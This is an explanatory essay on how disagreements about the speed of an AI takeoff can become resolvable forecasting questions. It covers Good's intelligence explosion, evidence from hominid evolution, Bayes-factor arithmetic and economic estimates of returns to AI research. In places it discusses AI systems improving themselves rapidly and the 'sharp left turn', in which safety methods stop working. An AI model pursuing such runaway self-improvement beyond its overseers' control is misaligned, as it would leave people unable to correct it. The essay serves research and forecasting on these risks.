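# Turning disagreements about AI takeoff into forecastable quantities

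## Takeoff, cruxes and what makes a question resolvable

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long it would last. Some expect a *fast takeoff* of days to months, and others a *slow takeoff* of years, in which AI would have large, visible effects on the world well before the end. The difference matters for policy. In *Takeoff speeds report*, a long modelling study, Davidson (2023) points out that a faster takeoff leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, leaves less time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and makes it more likely that one developer gets far ahead of everyone else.

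Much of the argument has relied on words like "rapid" and "gradual", which no observation could confirm or refute. Since the early 2010s, some researchers and forecasters have tried to replace them with measurable quantities.

### Good's argument

The classic statement of the idea is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

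Turing had made a looser claim in 1951, that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early ideas on the subject, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Turing didn't specify how long it would take, and Good's argument doesn't include a figure either.

Good's argument leaves open how large each improvement is and how long it takes. Suppose that each machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, on some chosen scale. After fifty generations, the machines are more than a hundred times better than the first. If a generation takes a week, this happens within a year. If it takes two years, it happens over a century, and few people would call that an explosion. If instead each improvement is half the size of the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), progress stalls about 21% above where it began, however quickly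 the generations come. Good therefore needed a further premise about the size of the steps. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. This premise still doesn't settle how long each step takes.

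In a passage that the site organism.earth quotes from the paper, Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which resolved his forecast but not the argument about the explosion, because that argument concerns how fast things change after such a machine arrives. People in the field now use *timelines* for the date of arrival and *takeoff* for what follows.

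### What people mean by "speed"

Barnett (2020) complained in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* that people would argue for "slow" or "fast" takeoff and then, when he asked what they meant, describe something quite different from what he had assumed. He lists about a dozen definitions.

Some of the confusion about takeoff speed is only about labels. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. The *AI Takeoff* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, describes a "soft" takeoff as one that takes years or decades. A three-year takeoff is therefore moderate for Bostrom, soft for the wiki, and slow in the sense now common. A translation table would fix that, but people would still use "speed" to cover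 how quickly AI's capabilities rise, how quickly its effects on the world rise, and whether either of them jumps.

Davidson separates capabilities from effects and gives each its own measure. For capabilities he mostly uses the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, where each task's weight is the money people earned doing it in 2020. For effects, one of his measures is the time the world economy takes to go from 5% annual growth to 20%. (Recent growth has been around 3%.)

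A takeoff in AI capabilities can be faster or slower than the takeoff in their effects. AI might become superhuman within months while regulation and safety worries keep it out of most workplaces for decades. Or firms might adopt each new generation of AI more quickly than the last, so that the effects arrive closer together than the capabilities did. Physical limits can also restrain the effects, since thinking can't replace materials such as the bricks in a house. In Davidson's growth model, raising the supply of cognitive labour to infinity while holding machinery and technology fixed increases output only about fourfold. Conversely, the economy could speed up without superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky cites the economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy full of software copies of human brains, in which world output doubles every few months although no mind is smarter than a person.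 Yudkowsky therefore treats a general economic speed-up as a different thesis from Good's.

Katja Grace, who studies the history of technological progress, calls an advance a discontinuity when it pushes some measure well above what past progress would predict, and she gives its size in years of past progress. If test scores had been rising by 10 points a year and one new system added 50, the discontinuity would be five years. A curve can be very steep and still contain no discontinuity in this sense. Barnett also reports a difficulty with this definition, which is that it depends on which stretch of the past one extrapolates. Someone who extended the trend of the 1700s would have been surprised by the ordinary progress of the 1800s.

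A smooth rise in capabilities also doesn't guarantee a smooth rise in effects. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post, makes this point by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. As an invented example, suppose the ordinary part stays at 100 while the AI part starts at 0.1 and quadruples every year. After three years the whole economy has grown by about 6%, which a statistician could easily attribute to other causes. After six years it is five times its original size, and it grew by more than 150% in the sixth year alone, although the AI part's growth rate never changed.

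People often take "slow" takeoff to mean "later" takeoff. Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, admits to having misread the term this way for a long time, and argues for "smooth" and "sharp" instead. If AI improves gradually, middling AI systems help to build the next ones, so powerful AI may well come sooner than it would if no AI were useful until the final breakthrough. Scott Alexander (2023) notes in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* that when the two curves are plotted together, the slow-takeoff curve is higher at every point.

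### Operationalization and the clairvoyant

An *operationalization* is a measurable stand-in for a claim, precise enough that observers would agree on whether it came true. In the best-known example from this debate, Paul Christiano defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period.

Writing a resolvable question is harder than it looks. The claim that AI will make the economy explode could become "Will the world economy grow by more than 20% in a year before 2045?" This is far better than "explode", but people could still disagree in 2045 about the answer. The wording leaves open whether growth is net of inflation, whether any twelve-month stretch counts or only a calendar year, whose figure decides, and what happens if the statistical office revises that figure two years later. Such points are settled in writing by the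 *resolution criteria*, the rules that fix how a forecasting question resolves, by what date and from which source. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that writes and resolves such questions automatically, includes clear and objective criteria among the things a good question needs.

Decision analysts check whether a question is clearly defined by imagining a clairvoyant who knows the whole future, including every newspaper report and instrument reading, but has no judgment. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, calls this the clarity test. "Will takeoff be fast?" fails because it doesn't specify where takeoff starts, where it ends or how many months count as fast. The growth question passes once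 someone has filled in the details.

Davidson's capability measure is a more instructive case, because it would be hard to resolve despite its precise-looking percentages and wage weights. In his sense, AI can "readily" perform a task only if the necessary workflow changes would be profitable and organisations could make them within a year if they made it a priority. Many organisations won't try, so the clairvoyant would have to judge what would have happened if they had, which newspapers don't report. Davidson acknowledges that most of his capability quantities are not straightforwardly measurable, at least not today, so although they work well in a model, they would be a poor basis for a bet.

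A question that passes the test may still be hard to resolve in practice. A clairvoyant could read an AI company's private records and see exactly how much of its research the AI systems were doing, but the person resolving the question in 2030 will have only what the company publishes.

### Questions that resolve and don't help

A question can be worthless for the argument at hand even if it is drafted well enough that everyone will agree on the answer. If the fast camp and the slow camp both put 90% on some AI system passing a certain exam next year, neither will have out-predicted the other, whatever the result. Or they may give quite different probabilities for reasons that have nothing to do with takeoff. Two people can disagree sharply about whether a particular AI company will go public by June, but learning the answer won't give either of them a reason to reconsider how fast AI will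 improve. They need a *crux*, which is a claim such that a person who changed their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. In a technique called double crux, two people look for a crux they share.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, compare two preliminary questions for estimating the chance of explosive growth, meaning annual world growth above 15%, by 2045. The first is whether AI will score above 70% by 2030 on APPS, a set of programming problems. In their illustration, forecasters put the chance of explosive growth at 45% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The second is whether the Red Sox, a baseball team, will win the 2030 World Series. Nobody will dispute the answer to that question, but it wouldn't change the forecast of explosive growth, which is 15% whether they win or lose.

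To put a number on the difference the paper defines an Evidence Ratio. Write X for the outcome people care about, A for the preliminary event and A′ for its failure to happen. Then

$$\text{Evidence Ratio}_A = \frac{|\text{mean } p(X|A) - \text{mean } p(X|A')|}{\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{SD } p(X|A) + \text{SD } p(X|A')\right)}$$

The numerator is the difference between the forecasters' average probability of X if A happens and their average if it doesn't. The denominator measures how much they still disagree in each case. SD is the standard deviation, and ε looks to be a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. If the forecasters' spread is 10 percentage points in both cases, the programming question scores about 3.5. The baseball question scores zero. The ratio is based on opinions, so it measures what forecasters expect to learn, and they could all be wrong about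 the link between programming scores and growth.

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist among the three, is known for running large forecasting tournaments, and the paper is partly a response to the long-standing complaint that they reward skill at trivia. It calls the underlying problem the trade-off between *rigour* and *relevance*. Questions that resolve cleanly within a year or two tend to have a doubtful connection to what anyone wants to know, while the questions that matter most may take decades to resolve, too late for the answers to be useful. Automated question generation has also favoured questions that are easy to resolve. According to Bosse and colleagues, earlier attempts relied on recurring data such as weather and stock prices, which limited the questions' variety and usefulness.

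It is hard to write resolvable questions about takeoff. World output is among the most rigorous measures available, but Davidson warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist. Capabilities are more relevant but much harder to measure. If the fast view is right, the decisive evidence may also arrive all at once, too late to use.

Karger and colleagues recommend managing the trade-off with a portfolio of questions, some easy to resolve but of uncertain relevance, and others clearly relevant but hard to resolve. For the short-run questions, they want clusters of early indicators that are each closely related to the long-run outcome but only loosely related to one another, so that each answer adds information. For the long-run questions, they propose that teams of skilled forecasters predict the median forecast of another such team, which gives feedback within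 days on questions about 2040. They concede that two teams may agree only because both have made the same mistake.

### How far one event moves two people

Even a good question, with a clean answer that really bears on takeoff, usually settles less than people hope. A small calculation shows why. The tool is the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable an observation is on one view than on the other. It works on odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, or 4. When the observation comes in, one multiplies:

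$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{Bayes factor}$$

Suppose Ana puts 20% on fast takeoff and Ben puts 80%. They agree that some event is twice as likely if takeoff will be fast as if it won't, and then the event happens. Ana's odds double from 0.25 to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%, and Ben's double from 4 to 8, which is 89%. Both correctly move in the same direction, but the gap between them only shrinks from 60 percentage points to about 56. Measured in odds, the disagreement doesn't shrink at all, because Ben's odds are still sixteen times Ana's.

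Ana would need to see four such events, each independent of the others, to reach the 80% where Ben started. By then Ben would be above 98%.

If the event doesn't happen, the size of the update depends on the two probabilities themselves and not only on their ratio. If the event has a 60% chance under fast takeoff and a 30% chance under slow takeoff, its absence has a Bayes factor of 40/70, or about 0.57. This lowers Ana's probability of fast takeoff to 12.5% and Ben's to about 70%. Beforehand, Ana should forecast the event at 36% and Ben at 54%. They differ by 60 points on takeoff but by only 18 points on the event they can observe, so a single outcome will do little to show which of them is the better forecaster.

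A larger Bayes factor would help, but hardly anyone expects the events that have very large ones to happen in many cases. Karger and colleagues give the example of a nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would change everyone's estimate of the risk of human extinction but is very unlikely. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea is far more likely but would barely change the estimate. Good questions fall between these extremes. Later work scores questions with two quantities that account for both the probability of an event and its effect on beliefs. The value of information is how far a person expects the answer to move their own belief, and the value of discrimination is how far the answer should narrow the gap between two people's beliefs.

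This assumed that Ana and Ben agreed on the factor of two. People arguing about takeoff often don't agree on such a factor, and they may discover this only after the event unless they wrote their numbers down in advance. If Ana had thought the event twice as likely under *slow* takeoff, she would have dropped to 11% while Ben rose to 89%, leaving them 78 points apart.

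## The claim that human intelligence outpaced evolution

Good's argument needs a premise about how much each gain in intelligence helps with the next one, and people usually look for evidence in human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split about six million years ago, which is recent for evolution, and since then only the human line has built cities or gone to the Moon. People who expect a fast takeoff often argue that human intelligence outpaced evolution and that AI could outpace humans in the same way. Yudkowsky makes this argument in detail in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

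### From hominids to self-improving machines

He begins with the evolution of hominid brains, which grew about fourfold over five million years. He thinks most of the improvement in intelligence came from better "algorithms" rather than from size. As far as he can tell, further improvements didn't get steadily harder for evolution to produce. Roughly 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each step up in intelligence had required ten times as much selection as the last, he would expect a very different history.

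Natural selection is also a poor engineer. It can't look ahead, so it reaches only those designs that it can build up through small changes, each of them useful by itself. That is why wheels, which people make easily, hardly ever occur in living things. Selection is slow, too. In a standard approximation, a new mutation that raises its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, in a population of N, it needs about

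$$\frac{2\ln N}{s}\ \text{generations.}$$

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% fitness advantage has a 6% chance of spreading to the whole population, and takes about 875 generations if it does. Yudkowsky reasons that if a process this slow and unreliable could produce humans from an ape-like ancestor, engineers who can plan should be able to make the same progress more easily.

Cultural change then produced farming, writing, science and computers within about 10,000 years. That is some 400 human generations, less than half of what the single mutation would need. People did all this without being able to redesign their brains. They couldn't buy faster neurons with the profits of farming or use science to change how memory works. An AI could do the equivalent by buying more computers or improving its own algorithms.

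Yudkowsky pictures a curve that relates the total effort spent on improving a mind to how able the mind is. Evolution pushed hominids along this curve from outside, at a fairly steady pace. A mind that improves itself supplies its own push, so its pace depends on how far it has already come. He therefore expects such a mind either to get stuck low on the curve, where it can't find improvements that matter, or to go faster and faster. (He expresses the return on each round of improvement as a multiplier, k.)

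To say that one process outpaced another is to compare two speeds. That takes a quantity that both processes produce, and a clock.

### Brain size, generations and wings

Brain volume is the easiest quantity to measure, because skulls fossilize. Fourfold growth in five million years is one doubling every 2.5 million years, or about 0.0007% per 25-year generation. But this is only the speed of evolution. Yudkowsky himself concludes that selection for larger brains has not been strong in very recent evolutionary history, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. By this measure, progress seems to have paused during the 10,000 years that produced civilization.

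The skulls do support part of his argument. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so brains should shrink when better wiring lets a smaller brain do the same thinking and further thinking brings little benefit. Hominid brains grew instead, so the benefits of extra thinking must have continued to outweigh the energy it used. The skulls also count against the idea that every modest gain in intelligence requires an exponential increase in hardware, since a fourfold increase in brain size was enough for the gains hominids made. Neither point shows how fast an AI would improve.

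Counting generations of selection per gain in ability suits the argument better, but selection on brains may not have been constant. If it was a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus* than before, the last 1.8 million years could contain as much selection on brains as all the time before them, and intelligence would have become much harder to improve. Yudkowsky doubts that stronger selection could hide such a large rise in difficulty. Selection can't favor a mutation that is useful only alongside another until the other is common. This limits how fast complex organs can evolve, and human brains do look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains. Mutations with tiny benefits also rarely spread. One with a 0.1% fitness advantage has a 0.2% chance of spreading through the population, and doing so takes about 26,000 generations, or 650,000 years. The mutations that did spread must therefore each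 have brought a fair advantage. He allows for an exception in sexual selection, where being slightly smarter than one's rivals may win far more mates than the intelligence itself would justify.

All of this concerns reproductive advantage, though, and nobody has a unit for the gain in ability. Yudkowsky imagines a reader asking how he knows that the step to *Homo erectus* wasn't ten times as large as the step from there to us. He answers, admitting that he is hand-waving, that throat shapes, tools and campfires look like roughly steady progress.

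Luck could also explain the hominids' speed. Evolving intelligence might be extraordinarily hard, and on planets where it failed nobody is around to notice. Yudkowsky responds by imagining a crowd of people who each have five hours to pick five locks, where every lock takes more than five hours on average. Almost everyone fails, but among the few who succeed, the five solutions tend to be spread evenly over the five hours, and a lock that normally takes a hundred hours takes no longer than one that normally takes ten. By the same logic, very improbable steps in evolution should lie far apart in the history of life, and the stretch from *Australopithecus* to modern humans is too short to be one of them.

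The remaining measure is the time each process takes to reach the same function, which at least compares like with like. Bats needed millions of years of selection to turn forelimbs into wings, and people flew an aeroplane in 1903. But it is hard to decide when the human attempt began. It took a few years if counted from the Wright brothers' experiments, about 10,000 from the start of farming, and more than two million from the first stone tools. The comparison also depends on which function is chosen. Bacteria copy themselves, but Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that human engineers had not yet built a fully self-replicating system.

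### Ten thousand years on different clocks

The same difficulty arises when people convert evolutionary time into AI research time. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) do this in a written dialogue, where they also looked for something to bet on. Christiano had argued that before any AI is great at improving itself, some AI will be mediocre at it. Yudkowsky agreed but thought the interval might be negligible. He wrote that humans went from being mediocre at improving their mental systems to being barely able to build AI in 10,000 years, a very short time on an evolutionary scale. He put the equivalent gap for AI at a month, or possibly an hour.

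He doesn't show a conversion, but it is easy to reconstruct one. Ten thousand years is about 0.17% of the six million since the split from chimpanzees. AI research is about 70 years old, and 0.17% of 70 years is about six weeks. If the clock starts with the first life, some four billion years ago, the same calculation gives about an hour and a half. Other starting points are no less reasonable:

| Start of the clock | Years ago | 10,000 years as a share | Same share of 70 years |
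|---|---|---|---|
| First life | 4 billion | 0.00025% | 1.5 hours |
| Mouse-like ancestors | 50 million | 0.02% | 5 days |
| Split from chimpanzees | 6 million | 0.17% | 6 weeks |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.8 million | 0.56% | nearly 5 months |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 3.3% | 2.3 years |

The human achievement is the same in every row, but the takeoff time it supposedly predicts ranges from an hour and a half to more than two years. That range includes both the fast and slow views of takeoff.

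It is hard to defend any row as the right one. Most of the four billion years went into evolving things like cells and limbs. The split from chimpanzees is a convenient marker because we can still compare ourselves with living chimpanzees, but Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, points out that the great human leap didn't come shortly after it. The 10,000 years are also a choice. Dating the leap from modern science, about 400 years ago, would shorten the six weeks to less than two days.

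The prediction also depends on how long AI research has taken. If it had taken 700 years to get this far instead of 70, scaling from the chimpanzee timeline would predict a gap of fourteen months. Slow progress in the past would then be evidence of slow progress later. That may be true, but it's a separate assumption about AI, and nothing in hominid history supports it.

### Whether evolution was aiming at intelligence

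Christiano's main reply, in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, is that chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because evolution never selected them for it. Their survival depends on other skills. Evolution also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge on, and the knowledge's future value to their descendants doesn't affect selection. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at culture may therefore have been possible for millions of years, but evolved only when conditions changed, and then quickly. On this account, traits that evolution selects for change gradually, while others can change suddenly. AI developers constantly aim at usefulness, so Christiano expects it to rise smoothly.

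He also argued, in a sentence that Yudkowsky quotes, that the human case can supply only a limited Bayes factor in favour of leaps. Let p be the probability, before looking at human history, that evolution neglected intelligence in this way. If it did, we should expect a sudden leap even if intelligence improves as smoothly as most technologies do. The leap therefore has a probability of at least p on the smooth view. Its probability on the rival view, that intelligence by nature arrives in leaps, can't exceed 1, so the Bayes factor in favour of leaps is at most 1/p. If p is 50%, the factor is at most 2. If p is 10%, it could be as high as 10, which would raise a belief in leaps from 20% to 71%.

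Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away the few awkward facts we have often don't deserve a high prior probability. He also thinks it doesn't matter what evolution was selecting for. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but less than 10% of our effect on the world. Natural selection can't have added very many genes in the time available, yet humans could master metallurgy and nuclear physics, which they had never been selected for. So some small changes to a mind's design bring a huge range of new abilities, and AI developers might come across one too.

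This shows that such places exist, but not that developers will reach one suddenly, with nothing nearly as useful in the years before, which is what he and Christiano disagree about. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo tries to make Christiano's reply more precise by splitting it into two questions: whether there are simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals that would make them much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs. Ngo gives 50% to the first and 30% to the second, and says both feel very difficult to operationalize meaningfully. Christiano's reply holds only if both answers are yes, which has a probability of 15% if the answers are independent.

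Ngo's figure for the developers is low partly because AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after the book *Perceptrons* criticized them. He also doubts that people would have predicted the huge value of cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example of it. Besides, developers choose a training objective but don't design the resulting network by hand. If they train AI on the hard tasks that are easiest to measure and hope the skills carry over to other tasks, abilities they weren't training for could jump, as Christiano says they did under evolution.

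### When culture overtook genes

In the dialogue, Christiano also objected to the idea that a new process must far outpace the old one. He said that expecting AI to take over from human researchers only once it is vastly faster is like predicting that cultural evolution will be infinitely fast. The more obvious prediction, he said, is that culture overtakes genetic evolution exactly when the two are equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when exactly in hominid history they had been equally fast.

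Nobody can answer him, because genetic and cultural changes have no common unit. But if culture once changed more slowly than genes, now changes faster, and sped up without a jump, the two were equally fast at some point, even if nobody can date it. This helps Christiano less than it might seem to, because the same is true of any continuous rise, however steep. The faster-growing process must double its speed about 6.6 times to go from a tenth of its rival's speed to ten times it. For AI, that would take more than six years if each doubling took a year, but less than seven weeks if each took a week. Christiano guesses that around the crossing point AI systems would take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as impactful, and he expects later doublings to be shorter.

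In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes the speedup of human culture to a feedback loop between culture and brain size. He argues that people without inherited knowledge aren't much more intelligent than other apes. As cooking, tools and hunting methods accumulated over many lifetimes, a bigger brain that was better at learning from others became more valuable, and bigger brains then allowed more knowledge to accumulate. Most species never enter this loop, because a large brain isn't worth having until there is plenty to learn, which itself requires large brains. Henrich speculates that living on the ground got our ancestors past this obstacle by freeing their hands and pushing them into larger groups, where they could watch one another.

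On Henrich's account, much of the gap between us and chimpanzees comes from the shift from hardly accumulating knowledge to accumulating it, which can happen only once. An AI somewhat better than people at learning from others would join a culture that already exists, so it wouldn't necessarily get as far ahead of people as humans got ahead of apes. Yudkowsky considered this possibility in 2013, but doubted that chimpanzees would understand linear algebra in a million years, even if they could pass skills directly from brain to brain. He accepted that humans may have crossed a threshold in communication, but thought we might be 1% of the way over it rather than 99%. In that case, AIs that copied themselves and shared their thoughts perfectly would still have most of the gains ahead of them.

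A threshold of this kind can also turn gradual improvement into sudden growth. Ngo cites experiments by Lewis and Laland which suggest that culture becomes rapidly more useful as copying becomes more accurate. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through about ten learners before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through about twenty, and at 99% about a hundred. A species whose copying improved steadily would therefore benefit little for a long time before the benefits grew quickly.

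Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, asks whether AI training contains anything similar. (The "sharp left turn" is the idea that AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead in many areas at once while the methods that kept it safe stop working.) Animals learn all their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die. They pass on their genes, which change very little in a generation. If a brain makes two small learning adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches their descendants, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genes. According to Pope, the human leap happened because culture began to preserve some of the learning that had previously been lost with each generation.

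Pope counts adjustments without knowing how much each contributes, so the 100,000 is very rough, but it could be a thousand times too high and culture would still be far ahead. The comparison with AI matters more. Developers use most of their computing power to train one large model and keep what it learns, so an AI has no reserve of discarded learning a billion times larger to draw on. Pope notes that when researchers tried training methods with an inner learner inside an outer one, the inner learner got only 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one, and later work did about as well with almost none of it. He still considers a fast takeoff possible, either because AIs speed up AI research or because they gather their own training data, but he objects to treating human evolution as evidence for one.

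### What remains to forecast

Geneticists and archaeologists may learn more about when natural selection began to favour intelligence, or when knowledge began to build up across generations. These findings should change a forecast for AI only if the forecaster can also name a cause that operated in hominids and will also operate in machines.

Yudkowsky came close to a forecast in 2013. He wrote that he would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach the human level, because the last part took evolution comparatively little time. But AI systems are superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, so even someone who knew the future couldn't say when AI reached the level of *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky added that if this timeline did occur, he would conclude that people had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without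 building anything like one.

If the human leap came from keeping what individuals learned during their lives, as Pope argues, a better question is whether AI systems will come to gain more from learning in use than from training. A tester could score a newly released model on a secret set of unfamiliar tasks, then let it work for six months, keeping its notes and any changes to its own network. The tester would then score it on similar tasks and divide its gain by the gain of the developer's next trained model over the original. The resolution criteria would have to name the tester and the tasks, and state how much computing power each kind of learning may use. They would also need a rule for a developer who trains the next model on what the old one learned at work, because the new model's gain would then come from both kinds of learning.

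If Pope is right, there is no untapped source of gains to raise the ratio, so it should stay below 1 or rise slowly past it. Someone who expects AI to follow the hominid pattern should expect the ratio to pass 1 and keep rising. A single test of whether the ratio exceeds 1 wouldn't show how long takeoff will last, so the tester should repeat the measurement with every new model and record how long the ratio takes to double.

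## Returns on cognitive reinvestment as a measurable exponent

Good's argument and the hominid evidence don't quantify how much further an AI would improve by using its gains in ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky calls this quantity the *returns on cognitive reinvestment*. In 2013 he proposed that people on every side of the takeoff debate write down their views of these returns as growth curves, so that everyone could see which curves were inconsistent with history. Economists have since expressed part of the question as a single exponent, r, and estimated it from data on chess programs, image recognition and language models.

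### Fizzle, combustion, explosion

Yudkowsky introduced the idea using the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplier k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if k is above 1. Adding bricks raised k because each neutron then had more chances to hit an atom before leaving the pile.

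Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, when the products of earlier fissions decay. Without these late neutrons, k would have been 0.9946, too low to keep the reaction going. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on k.

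Yudkowsky didn't claim that AI would behave like uranium. He used the pile to set out three views of AI that improves itself.

In the "intelligence fizzle" scenario, k is below 1. On this view, most interesting problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance, so an AI that puts effort w into improving itself gains only log(w). Reinvesting the gain hardly helps. If w is 1,000 and the logarithm is natural, the gain is 6.908 after one round and 6.915 after two, and it barely changes after that. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy, and it might be cheaper to keep employing people.

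In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, k is slightly above 1. The world economy is full of clever people who reinvest what they earn and discover, yet it has grown at a roughly steady exponential rate for decades. Supporters of this view see no reason why artificial minds should change that pattern. AI would raise the growth rate gradually as it took over more of the world's mental work. Yudkowsky attributes this view roughly to Robin Hanson.

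Yudkowsky's own view is the "intelligence explosion", in which k is far above 1 even for improvements an AI can make quickly, such as rewriting its software or getting more computers. Such an AI wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories. He thought the three views were points on a spectrum, and that the spectrum reduced several independent variables to one.

### Letting history rule out curves

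To compare the views properly, Yudkowsky wanted each to come with growth curves relating total investment to output, exact enough that their consequences could be calculated. Each person would then state which historical observations ruled out which curves, and their prior assumptions about which curves were plausible.

Someone might believe, for example, that each gain in intelligence takes ten times the effort of the last. To fit the hominid evidence, they would have to give up that view or say explicitly that selection on brains grew much stronger over time, so others would know what to argue about.

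Yudkowsky called his plan "three steps toward formality". The first step is to take one speaker at a time and check whether any set of curves makes that person's argument consistent. The second is to build a common model that contains everyone's curves, with a table of which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which observations count against them. The third and most ambitious is to give every plausible combination of curves a prior probability, favouring simple ones, and to update on history. Yudkowsky warned against fitting a single best curve, because nobody knows exactly how hard each stage of human evolution was. He thought even a successful model would support firm answers to only a few yes-or-no questions. He expected one of those answers to be that an intelligence explosion will happen, because he believed history had ruled out most regular curves that don't lead to one.

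The later economic work is much narrower than this plan. It takes one family of curves, with two exponents, and tries to measure them.

### From a multiplier to an exponent

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what happens once AI systems can do all the work of AI research. AI could improve through better software alone, such as new training methods, without waiting for new chips, which sceptics often point out take a long time to design and make. If these software improvements make progress faster and faster, the result is a *software intelligence explosion*.

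Whether that happens depends on a race between two forces. Better software supplies more AI researchers, but improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Let S be the level of AI software, which is roughly how much useful AI work a developer can get from a fixed amount of computing power, and let L be the amount of research labour. A standard model from the economics of innovation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, then gives the growth rate of software as

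$$\frac{dS/dt}{S} = c\,L^{\lambda}S^{-\beta}$$

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes software grow about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers make progress about 30% more slowly each time software doubles.

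As long as people do the research, software can keep growing at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing too. Along such a steady path, the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research labour equals λ/β. This ratio is r, the number of times software doubles when research input doubles. (Economists count cumulative input, since a company that doubles its staff overnight doesn't have twice as good software in the morning.)

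Now suppose that AI does the research. Twice as good software means twice as much AI labour on the same computers, so L rises in proportion to S. Substituting this into the equation gives

$$\frac{dS/dt}{S} = c'\,S^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where c′ is another constant. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, growth speeds up as software improves. If r is below 1, it slows down. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

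With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. With λ at 0.35 and the same β, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes about 11% more time. If the first doubling takes three months in both cases, the eleventh takes six weeks when r is 1.2 and eight and a half months when r is 0.7. The first ten doublings, which improve software about a thousandfold, take 22 months in the fast case and 50 in the slow one. In the fast case, the equation must stop holding before 45 months, because by then the ever-shorter doublings would have made software infinitely good.

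Yudkowsky's k is a different number from r, although both have a threshold at 1. In a pile with a constant k above 1, the neutron count grows exponentially, doubling at a fixed interval, whether k is 1.0006 or, as in a bomb, about 2.3. In the software model, exponential growth corresponds to an r of exactly 1, and with an r above 1 growth is faster than exponential. With k below 1 the reaction dies out, but software with an r of 0.7 keeps improving without limit, at an ever slower rate. It can still improve a thousandfold in just over four years.

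### Estimates from chess engines and image recognition

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tried several ways of measuring r for different kinds of software. They had the best data for Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved continually. They measured output by converting its rating gains between 2013 and 2024 into reductions in the computing power it needed to play equally well, and input by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Their best fit gives a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 on r. If AI took over work with these exponents, each doubling would take about 6% longer than the last. But the standard error is too large to rule out an r above 1.

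Dividing the growth rate of output by that of input gives r when the two grow steadily together, but in the chess data they didn't, so the result is misleading. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, for example, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the testing by 23% a year, which would put r at 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

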